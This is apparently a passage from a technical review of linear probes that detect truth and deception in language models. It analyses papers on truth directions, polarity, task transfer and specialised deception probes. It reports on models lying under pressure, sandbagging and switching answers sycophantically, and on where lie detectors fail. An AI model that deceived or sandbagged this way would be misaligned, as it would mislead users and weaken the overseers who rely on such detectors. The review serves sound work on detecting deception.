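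The relative strength of the two directions also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* traces them through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated, t_P had weakened, and the probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones.

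Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in the closely related Llama 3 8B, so the two-dimensional structure they found may be a stage in the model's processing. Plausibly, the model first represents that Paris and France match, then combines this with the "not" to compute whether the whole statement is true. If so, a developer could avoid much of the problem by probing a later layer.

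Other results suggest that not every model completes this process. The reversal in Qwen2.5 1.5B occurred as late as layer 14 of 28. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at all three layers they tried in a 60-layer model (52, 56 and the last), although their method differed too much for a direct comparison. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negations in Llama 2 7B but succeeded in Llama 3.1 70B, which also fits the idea that more capable models handle negation better.

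### A third category

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that truth needs more than one dimension, but for a different reason. A model may have no information about a statement, and should then represent it as neither true nor false. They tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained separate probes for true, false and neither, and found that the "true" and "false" directions were far from exact opposites.

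Each probe had to separate one category from both of the others, which makes this result less surprising than it seems. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented things at (0, 3). A difference-of-means probe for "true" subtracts the average of the other two, (−0.5, 1.5), from (1, 0), which gives the direction (1.5, −1.5). The same calculation for "false" gives (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are perpendicular, even though true and false statements lie at opposite ends of a line. The experiment is clearer evidence of a dimension for lack of knowledge than of separate directions for truth and falsehood.

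TTPD often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence, and it transferred poorly between topics. The comparison puts TTPD at a disadvantage because it was designed for two categories, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allowed it to label a statement "neither" when its prediction was uncertain.

The TTPD direction did affect what the models wrote. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation along each method's direction just before the end of a sentence, then measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. In standardised units, the effect was 0.41 for TTPD, 0.16 for the difference of means and 0.44 for their own method. A direction can therefore influence a model's output even if it classifies statements on new topics poorly.

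### One direction or several

The polarity results suggest that training a probe on one kind of statement does not always find a general truth direction. Affirmative and negated statements about the same cities differ by a single word, yet a probe trained on one kind can be systematically wrong about the other. If negation alone can make a probe fail, we can't assume that a probe will transfer between fabrication and sandbagging.

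The same results are compatible with one direction that separates all true statements from false ones. TTPD itself ends up using a single direction. Its last step adds a multiple of the score along t_G to a multiple of the score along q, and

w₁(t_G·a) + w₂(q·a) = (w₁t_G + w₂q)·a

so the classifier is an ordinary linear probe. The two dimensions describe how activations change with truth and polarity, but deciding whether a statement is true takes only one number.

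The performance of t_G on data not used to fit it supports the view that it is a general truth direction. The existence of t_G is not strong evidence by itself, because one direction can separate true from false for both affirmative and negated statements even if the model represents truth for the two kinds along perpendicular directions.

A reader of the online summary suggested that t_G might be a combination of several features, some of which could reverse in other conditions, such as in French text. The reply agreed that the experiments couldn't rule this out and that many more tests were needed, but pointed out that t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, sentences ending in an exclamation mark, and the realistic scenarios. This seems right, since the tests make it unlikely that t_G is an accident of the training sentences, but an untested condition could still cause another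 reversal, as negation did.

Consistency across models doesn't settle how many truth directions there are either. Vicidomini fitted a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a place's continent, in 14 models from six families. The pattern of similarities among these directions correlated positively between models in all 91 pairs. Several directions can therefore be universal in Bürger and colleagues' sense.

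### Truth, polarity and intent

Polarity is a property of a sentence, and a model can tell the same lie with or without "not". "The tests passed" and "The tests did not fail" are equally deceptive if the tests failed. Finding t_P is therefore not evidence that models represent different kinds of deception separately.

The two-dimensional account also provides no evidence about intent. The labels in its formula record whether a sentence is true, and researchers wrote most of the sentences and fed them to the model, so the model was not deceiving anyone. Bürger and colleagues define lying as knowingly outputting false statements, which does not require an aim to mislead. In their realistic scenarios the model does lie, but a detector that responds only to falsehood could still separate the lies from the honest replies, because only the lies are false.

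Testing for intent would require statements that are false or deceptive but not both. One example is a true statement meant to mislead, like Mr. Bronston's answer about the Swiss bank account. Its τ is +1, so a perfect truth probe would label it honest. Berger makes this objection to lie detectors in general, since they don't distinguish deception from lying.

In role-play, by contrast, a model may write something false without necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when distinguishing true from false answers given by the same character. Correcting for polarity may therefore not be enough to identify falsehoods, let alone intent to deceive.

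## The case for separate representations by task and by type of deception

Some researchers argue that models have several task-specific representations of truth and no general one, because tasks such as recalling a capital city, finding an answer in a passage and solving a sum require different information and different steps. Even adding "not" to a sentence can reverse a truth probe's predictions, and tasks differ by much more than one word. Similarly, Natarajan and colleagues suggest that lying under social pressure, concealing something strategically and fabricating a claim involve different processes in the model. If each process produces a different pattern of activations, there is no reason to expect a probe trained on one kind of deception to work on another.

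### Correct answers in seven tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that representations differ by task, using seven sets of questions. Natural Questions and SimpleQA ask for general knowledge, TriviaQA and SQuAD come with a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP has simple arithmetic, and GSM8K has harder word problems. Three models of up to 8 billion parameters wrote answers, and another language model labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. Azizian and colleagues then trained a separate logistic regression probe for each task on the activation at the end of the answer.

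In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The main exception was the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a similarity above 0.7. Transfer followed a similar pattern. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, but there was little transfer to or from biology and mathematics. Across all pairs, the similarity of two probes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much performance fell when a probe was used on the other's questions.

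"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for cosine similarities below 0.5. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. Even if activations varied along only 100 dimensions, the typical value would be 0.1. Two probes with a similarity of 0.4 would therefore be much more alike than two random directions.

The better evidence comes from testing detectors on tasks absent from their training data. Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, leaving out each task in turn, and performance fell substantially for every task. A more flexible detector, made of 16 small neural networks and a component that chose among them, did no better than the linear probe, even when they tuned its settings on the test task.

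They then gave the six existing probes, θ₁ to θ₆, an unusual advantage. They used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

Because the weights could be negative, this method could correct a probe that ranked answers in reverse or cancel a misleading feature that some of the probes shared. The combination still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh task, which suggests that some of the useful information in each task lies outside the span of the other six probes.

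A probe trained on all seven tasks together came close to the performance of the seven separate probes, so one direction could serve every task once the training data included them all. Adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well, which only rules out strong opposition between them. Azizian and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping probes would have interfered with each other, but adding seven identical probes would give the same direction again and do no harm.

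These findings seem to conflict with those of Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose probe transferred to new kinds of task. This may be partly because their probe was trained on 41 datasets, and six tasks are too few for such transfer.

The labels may matter more, because a wrong answer in Azizian and colleagues' experiment is usually an honest mistake. If the model believes the answer, there is no reason to expect its activations to mark the answer as false, and a probe can only detect signs that the model was unsure or that the question was hard. Those signs could easily vary by task. An unfamiliar name might predict a mistake in trivia, and a long chain of steps might predict one in arithmetic. The study is good evidence that no simple direction predicts a model's mistakes on every task, but weaker evidence about lies, where the model has the right answer and says something else.

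Poor transfer between tasks is a large practical problem for anyone who wants to predict mistakes. Azizian and colleagues tried to get a probe to accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers as correct on unfamiliar tasks. With its ordinary threshold, the probe accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A much more cautious method of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

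### Task directions in five models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, independently found low similarities between the directions for three tasks in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school science questions (ARC-Challenge), high-school biology questions from the exam collection MMLU, and TruthfulQA. They supplied the answers themselves, so good-faith mistakes by the model are less of a problem. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, then averaged these differences over at most 50 questions per task.

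The highest cosine similarity between any two task directions was 0.311, for science and biology in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most pairs were below 0.17, and in Llama 3.1 8B none exceeded 0.10. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models use independent subspaces for different notions of a correct answer.

Their transfer results support this conclusion for one pair of tasks and undermine it for another. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

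| Direction and test | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science direction on biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Biology direction on biology | 0.0 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Science direction on TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA direction on TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

In all three models, the science direction worked better on biology than biology's own direction did. MMLU supplied only 10 to 30 training examples per subject, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this made the estimate noisy. Noise alone can make two estimates of the same direction look unrelated. Suppose that the true direction u has length 1 and that the estimates are u + e₁ and u + e₂, where the errors have lengths r₁ and r₂. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to u and to each other, so the cosine similarity is about

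1 / √((1 + r₁²)(1 + r₂²))

If each error is twice as long as u, the similarity is 0.2, even though both are estimates of the same direction. The low similarity between science and biology is therefore poor evidence of separate representations.

The gap between science and TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. TruthfulQA's own direction raised accuracy by about 40 points, so it can't be mostly noise, and the science direction produced only a small part of that gain. But Armstrong and colleagues interpret TruthfulQA's direction as separating careful answers from overconfident ones, so the two directions may represent truth and caution rather than two kinds of truth.

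The form of an answer matters too. Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five answers that a model had written freely to each TriviaQA question. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Perfect choices would have given 46.7%. They attribute the poor result to the change from short, supplied answers to longer sentences. Tasks usually differ in format as well as subject, so when a direction fails to transfer between them, the failure doesn't show which difference caused it.

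### Sixteen kinds of dishonest instruction

In none of these experiments was a model told to deceive, but Natarajan and colleagues did give such instructions. They used the method of training a probe to distinguish honest from dishonest instructions while the model repeats the same opening of a factual statement. They wrote a pair of instructions for each of the sixteen kinds of deception in their taxonomy. For concealment, the dishonest instruction is to hide how the model knows things or leave out relevant context. For pressure, it is to prefer a convenient answer to an accurate one. Seven control pairs covered behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking and role-play, and another 34 pairs varied the wording of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

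They first asked which choices in building a probe matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, set of facts, layer and tokens, and scored each probe on held-out replies from three deception datasets. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in AUROC among the four choices. The share for a choice such as the instruction is

Σ (average for the probe's instruction − overall average)² / Σ (probe's score − overall average)²

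where both sums run over all the probes. Suppose that instruction A scores 0.60 at one layer and 0.62 at another, and instruction B scores 0.80 and 0.82. The overall average is 0.71. The instruction accounts for 0.04 of the total of 0.0404, or 99%, and the layer for the remaining 1%.

In the real experiment, the instruction explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction explained 71.0% and no other choice explained more than 5.8%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent behind a reply rather than its content, since changing the facts made little difference.

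The case for separate probes requires that the best instruction differ between kinds of deception. The instruction can explain a large share of the variation even when this is not so. In the example with instructions A and B, it explains almost all of the variation, yet B is the better choice for every kind of deception.

Natarajan and colleagues looked for this by testing the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies, including sandbagging, instructed lies and several parts of the MASK benchmark. Their baseline was the default instruction pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

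| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Default instruction about an honest or deceptive person | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | Best average on held-out replies from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | Best of the sixteen on that dataset's own results | 0.797 |

The last figure is weaker evidence for specialised probes than it looks, because Natarajan and colleagues chose those probes after seeing the results. A developer without labelled examples of the deception in question could not make the same choice. Picking the highest of sixteen scores also inflates the figure. If sixteen equally good probes had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.05 too high on average. The real errors are correlated because all the probes score the same replies, so the inflation is probably smaller.

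They also report that on every dataset at least one of the sixteen probes beat the baseline. Chance alone could easily produce this result. If all seventeen probes were equally good and chance decided their order, the probability that at least one of the sixteen would beat the baseline on a given dataset would be 16/17. The probability of this happening on all of ten independent datasets would be (16/17)¹⁰, or about 55%.

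Comparing 0.797 with 0.721 also puts the single probe at a slight disadvantage. Natarajan and colleagues chose it using examples from only three datasets, whereas the specialised probes were chosen using results from all ten. A single probe chosen the same way might have scored higher than 0.721.

Some of the individual gains are too large to be due to chance. On MASK questions where the model lies about well-known facts under pressure, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.374 and the probe for pressure reached 0.697. On sandbagging, a concealment instruction raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. The gain was only 0.001 on a game in which the model tries to convince the user of something false, where the baseline scored 0.984 and the best specialised probe scored 0.985.

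One example suggests why the baseline can fall below 0.5. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. When the model answers truthfully, the baseline probe flags the reply as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline classifies a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

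### Do the specialised probes match their kinds?

Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks that are more informative than picking the best probe in hindsight. In the first, they split each dataset in half, picked the best of the sixteen probes on one half and ranked all sixteen on the other. The chosen probe came first in 45% of cases and in the top three in 67%, compared with about 6% and 19% by chance. Some probes therefore perform reliably better than others on a given dataset, but this doesn't show that a person could predict the best one from the kind of deception alone.

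The second check tested this on a new dataset for each of the sixteen kinds of deception, generated by telling the model to deceive in that way or not to, with different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the baseline for 12. Knowing the kind in advance helps, but for the other 8 kinds at least three mismatched probes did better than the matching one.

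Matching probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery had AUROCs of about 0.99 or higher, but many mismatched probes also did well on these kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that this points to a signal that several kinds share. The new datasets also resemble the training data, because in both the model is told to deceive in a particular way. A matching probe may partly detect the instruction, and it would lose that advantage on a model that deceives without being told to.

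The scores also suggest fewer than sixteen distinct signals. Natarajan and colleagues measured how closely each pair of probes' scores matched across all the test replies and grouped the probes with similar scores.

| Group | Instructions | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure | 0.53 |
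| 3 | Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit | (one probe) |
| 5 | The seven controls | 0.47 to 0.84 |

Natarajan and colleagues interpret the deceptive groups as a small number of core directions for deceptive intent. This interpretation qualifies the case for separate representations, because it would leave about four directions instead of sixteen. A developer might then cover most kinds of deception with a few probes.

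The groups don't match any obvious division of deception, though. Concealment is in the same group as overt lies, while evasion, which also withholds information, is in another group with forgery. The counterfeit instruction tells the model to make up sources or evidence, and the forgery instruction tells it to fabricate details or evidence. These requests are nearly the same, yet their probes fell into different groups. The wording of the instructions may have affected the groups as much as the kinds of deception did.

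Correlated scores also don't imply similar directions. If Σ describes how activations vary together across the test replies, the correlation between the scores of probes θ₁ and θ₂ is

θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √((θ₁ᵀΣθ₁)(θ₂ᵀΣθ₂))

If the two numbers in each activation have a correlation of 0.8, the scores from the perpendicular probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) also have a correlation of 0.8, even though the probes' cosine similarity is 0. Differences in topic or length, unrelated to deception, could produce such a correlation. The number of groups roughly indicates how many detectors behave differently on these datasets, not how many directions there are in the model.

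Linear probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations clearly separate deceptive from honest replies within each dataset, but that separation is hard to find without training examples from the same dataset. Some of these probes may rely on cues peculiar to one dataset, so the near-perfect scores don't show that each dataset has its own representation of deception.

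Natarajan and colleagues also suggest combining several specialised probes, but this produces more false alarms. If four probes each flag 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, together they flag about 3.9%, and sixteen such probes flag about 15%. To compensate, the developer has to raise the thresholds, so each probe catches fewer lies. The experiments with specialised probes covered only one layer of Gemma 2 9B, so the best set of probes may be different for another model.

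### Counting directions by removing them

A different kind of evidence comes from Boxo and colleagues, who counted directions by removing them one at a time. They gave models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters a question with two options and told them to argue persuasively for one, which was sometimes the wrong one. A probe then tried to tell from the last token whether the argument was deceptive. After training a probe with weights w, they removed its direction from every activation x:

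x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

Boxo and colleagues repeated this until a new probe did no better than chance. It took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They take this as evidence of many distinct directions related to deception.

The count would be large even if the model represented deception in only one way. The six answers from the start of this reference show why. Honest answers were at (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and lies at (4, 2), (5, 4) and (6, 3), so each lie is an honest answer shifted by (3, 1). Logistic regression found the direction (1, 0), and the difference of means was (3, 1). The table shows the scores that remain after removing each direction, multiplied by a constant where this gives whole numbers.

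| Direction removed | Honest answers | Lies | AUROC of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 4, 3 | 0.78 |
| (3, 1) | 2, 7, 3 | 2, 7, 3 | 0.5 |

Suppose lies differ from honest answers by a shift along (3, 1). If the method removes (1, 0) first, part of the shift remains, so a second probe still works and the count rises to two. If it removes (3, 1) first, the whole shift is gone and the count stays at one. The count depends on which direction the method finds first, though the difference between lies and honest answers is the same in both cases.

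*LEACE* (2023), a study of how to erase a concept from activations, proves the general result that linear probes do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. For the usual kinds of training loss, a linear probe's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average activation. If lies and honest answers have the same average activation, the probe gives that average the same score in both groups, so its loss can't be lower than the loss from always guessing that score.

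With two groups, removing the difference-of-means direction always makes the averages equal. Marks and Tegmark point out that, for their truth probes, deleting this single direction therefore removes everything a linear probe could learn about the label from that data. A little may remain on new data, because the training averages are only estimates.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, measured how much the two methods can differ. They tried to remove information about a person's gender from the activations that an older language model, BERT, produced for short biographies. A linear probe initially identified gender with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Deleting one carefully chosen direction reduced the probe's accuracy to 52.5%. After one round of the repeated method, which Boxo and colleagues also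 used, accuracy was still 99.0%, and the method needed about 100 rounds to bring it down to a level similar to that of the single deletion.

Earlier researchers had taken the many rounds as a sign that gender needs many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that one direction was enough for a linear probe, and proved, for linear regression, that the repeated method doesn't generally find the smallest set. The count of nearly 100 for deception is close enough to the count for gender that it needs no special explanation. The count measures redundancy, or how many different directions carry some information about the same label. Models with longer activation vectors have more room for such directions, which may partly explain why the count was higher in the larger models.

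However, one deletion is enough for any label with two values, so its success is not evidence for a single representation of deception either. In the earlier example, honest answers are near (0, 0), fabrications near (1, 3) and concealments near (1, −3), so the average deceptive answer is at (1, 0) if the two kinds are equally common. Deleting that direction leaves a linear probe unable to separate deception from honesty, but the second number still separates fabrication from concealment perfectly.

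A researcher would have to label the kinds of deception to count them. With k groups, the differences between their averages span at most k − 1 directions. *LEACE* reports that removing 17 dimensions was enough to erase the distinction among 18 parts of speech in BERT. The iterative method had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds and still had not erased it. Boxo and colleagues had only a two-way label, so they could not count kinds of deception from their data.

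### Training on one kind of lie or on all of them

*Beyond Liars' Bench* describes a more direct test of whether the type of deception matters. The researchers trained five versions of a logistic regression probe. For four of them, they added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of deceptive and truthful replies, to the training data. The added lies were all fabrications in one version, all omissions in another, all exaggerations in a third and a mixture in the fourth. The fifth version had no added examples. They tested the probes on four sets of replies from the benchmark Liars' Bench, using an early layer and a later layer of Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table shows which training data worked best in each case.

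| Test set | What the lie is | Best at the early layer | Best at the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A false claim about the model itself | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | No added lies | No added lies |
| Harm pressure, choice | A wrong answer to a dangerous question | Fabrication | Omission |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | Denying dangerous knowledge | Omission | Omission |

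The probe trained on a mixture of lies was never the best, and on average it was the weakest at the early layer and close to the weakest at the later one. This fits the view that kinds of deception have separate representations, because combining them in training could make a direction that works for one kind less accurate. It is also evidence against the idea that more varied lies automatically make a better probe.

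But the researchers did no significance tests, so the differences may be partly noise. If the five training sets were equally likely to win each of eight independent comparisons, the mixture would have about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of winning none. The mixture also came from a single source and varied the kind of lie but not the situation, whereas the broad training sets that worked well for Ying and colleagues and for Hollinsworth and colleagues varied much more.

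The failures were large even where the training data seemed well chosen. At the later layer, a probe trained with fabrications had an AUROC of 0.84 on the convincing game, 0.56 on the gender secret, 0.31 on dangerous multiple-choice questions and 0.13 on denials of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suggest that the last score is so low because the model represents these denials in the opposite way from ordinary fabrications. A second feature could also reverse the ranking, as relative size did for number comparisons. The lies in this test set withhold dangerous knowledge and the honest replies admit to it, so a probe that responded to cooperation with a harmful request would score the honest replies as more deceptive.

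The kind of lie in the training data was also a poor guide to which probe would work. Choosing a wrong answer is closer to fabrication than to omission, but the probe trained on omissions detected it best at the later layer. Denying knowledge of the user's gender is a form of concealment, but adding omissions to the training data did not help detect it. A developer who matched the probe to the kind of deception, as advised, would have chosen wrongly in both cases. The circumstances of a lie, such as a harmful request or an instruction to keep a secret, may affect transfer more than whether the lie is a fabrication, an omission or an exaggeration.

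## The case that general and specific directions coexist

Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another, but a probe trained on several kinds together can work on all of them. Ying and colleagues argue that these results are compatible. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some directions that separate truth from falsehood in every domain, some that work in several, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain learns a blend of these because its training data can't distinguish them. The model may therefore have both general and specific directions whether or not the probe transfers to other domains.

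### Ten datasets

Ying and colleagues compared ten datasets. Five of them cover different types of truth and form a collection called FLEED, after the initials of the types.

| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
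| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong" | The same action: "This is wrong" |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for every type except ethical truth, about 1,200 per type, half of them true. It produced the false ones by adding a "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The tested model wrote none of this text but received each statement as if it were its own reply, usually to a request for a fact. These five sets therefore test how the model represents truth, not whether it is deceiving anyone.

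The model itself wrote the replies in the sycophantic set. Ying and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, which Llama 3.3 70B did in 8.5% of cases, they counted the reply as a lie. The matching honest example had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the answer the model had originally given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

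In the expectation-inverted set, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the reply is a true or false statement from an earlier study. Because the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. The last three sets contain a model's own replies in role-play, insider trading and sandbagging scenarios.

### Good transfer, with two exceptions

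In the main experiments, Ying and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B over each reply and trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes for the five truth types also worked well on one another's statements, and on some of the role-play, insider trading and sandbagging replies. The layer and probe settings may inflate these scores slightly, because Ying and colleagues chose them for good transfer within FLEED.

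Transfer between the ethical truth set and statements about triangles or Peter Pan is especially informative because shared wording is unlikely to explain it. Every reply in the ethical truth set is one of two sentences, so the wording gives little indication of whether the reply is true. A probe has to pick up how the reply fits the action the user described.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets, and probes from earlier studies failed there too. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on FLEED, well below chance. But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. They take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

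The labelling of the expectation-inverted set makes it doubtful that this direction represents truth. A model that plays a dishonest person and says that Paris is in France has broken its instructions, but it hasn't said anything it represents as false. On this set, a perfect detector of falsehood would have an AUROC of 0, and a perfect detector of broken expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The pooled probe has to score false statements above true ones in FLEED and do the reverse in this set. It may track departures from what the prompt calls for, or combine features that each work in only some of the sets.

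Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a similar ambiguity in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the required answer always match, so a probe trained on these conversations could be tracking either. In a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned the game through rewards, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.

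Jayabahu labelled the training data by truth, whereas Ying and colleagues labelled theirs by what the user expected, and pooled training succeeded in both cases. Pooled training may therefore recover whichever property the researcher labels. If so, its success doesn't show which of the two the model represents as honesty.

The sycophantic set has a different weakness, because some of its examples may not be lies. Llama switched more often when its first answer had been uncertain or wrong, and a model given the opinion of a professor of physics may be persuaded by it. It would then represent its new answer as true, and a good truth probe should classify that answer as honest. Ying and colleagues tried keeping only questions on which the model's first answer had a probability above 0.5, and separately only those it had first answered correctly, and the results hardly changed. These filters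 help, but a model that gave its first answer a probability of 60% could still be persuaded, so some of the failure on this set may come from sincere changes of answer.

### Comparing probes by the data they classify

Ying and colleagues then asked whether the angles between probes explain which ones transfer. They replaced the plain cosine similarity with a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data:

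aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Take the probes a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5), and suppose that the two numbers in an activation vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The plain and weighted similarities are

(1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

(100 × 1 − 1 × 25) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 25) = 75 / 125 = 0.6

The two probes will usually rank examples in a similar order, because the second number hardly varies and differences in the first account for most of the variation in both scores. The plain cosine makes the probes look nearly opposite because their weights on the second number have opposite signs.

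In linear fits across all pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was near zero, even though the definitional probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the empirical data. The nearly perpendicular task directions found in other studies are therefore weak evidence that models represent truth separately for each task.

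An R² of 0.98 is weaker support for the spectrum hypothesis than it appears, because most of it follows from the definition. One of the two probes was trained on the same kind of data as the test set and classifies it almost perfectly, so its scores closely follow the labels. If another probe's scores correlate with these, it will also tend to rank lies above honest answers, which is what AUROC measures.

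Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out the relationship. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two groups, divided by the spread of scores within a group. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the best possible probe separates the groups very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²).

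| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The line 0.5 + 0.56 × (weighted cosine) is within about 0.02 of the AUROC in every row.

The measure also works for concepts other than truth. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found an R² of 0.98 for probes that classify the gender of a writer or of a person in a text, and 0.94 for standard language tasks such as sorting reviews by sentiment. The measure requires labelled examples from the target domain, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a detector will catch a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples. It works less well with difference-of-means probes, for which R² fell to 0.79.

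### Isolating the directions

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues adapted the method of repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction. Their version, Stratified INLP, works in stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from every activation, and train another on what remains. Five rounds give five perpendicular directions.
2. Do the same with smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to find and remove directions that only those domains share.
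3. For each domain separately, extract four more directions from what is left.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. Most of the directions from the last stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific directions coexist.

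The five general directions could represent fewer than five concepts, because repeatedly finding and removing directions can reveal many for a single property, as it did for gender in BERT.

In each of the ten datasets, the average true and false activations differ by one vector, and these ten vectors span at most ten dimensions. By the theorem in *LEACE*, removing those dimensions would have stopped linear probes from detecting truth in any of the ten training sets. But Ying and colleagues list 14 shared directions in their main text and 22 in their appendix, and probes could still detect truth after those directions were removed. The number of directions therefore reflects the method at least as much as the model. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't ideal for erasure and say they chose it because it produces several accurate directions.

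The directions from the last stage may instead reflect how one dataset was written, since a cue in its wording would also be accurate in that dataset and useless elsewhere. For example, Gemini might have used a certain kind of phrase more often in its false definitions than in its true ones. Ying and colleagues mention that model-written data may contain spurious features. Running Garg's test of wording alone on FLEED would help separate specific truth directions from directions that track wording.

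### Erasing one type of truth

To look for directions between the two extremes, Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and then retrained all the probes. They used LEACE, which makes a label linearly unreadable while changing the activations as little as possible. It first rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, then removes the direction that predicts the label, and finally reverses the rescaling. For a label with two values, these steps amount to

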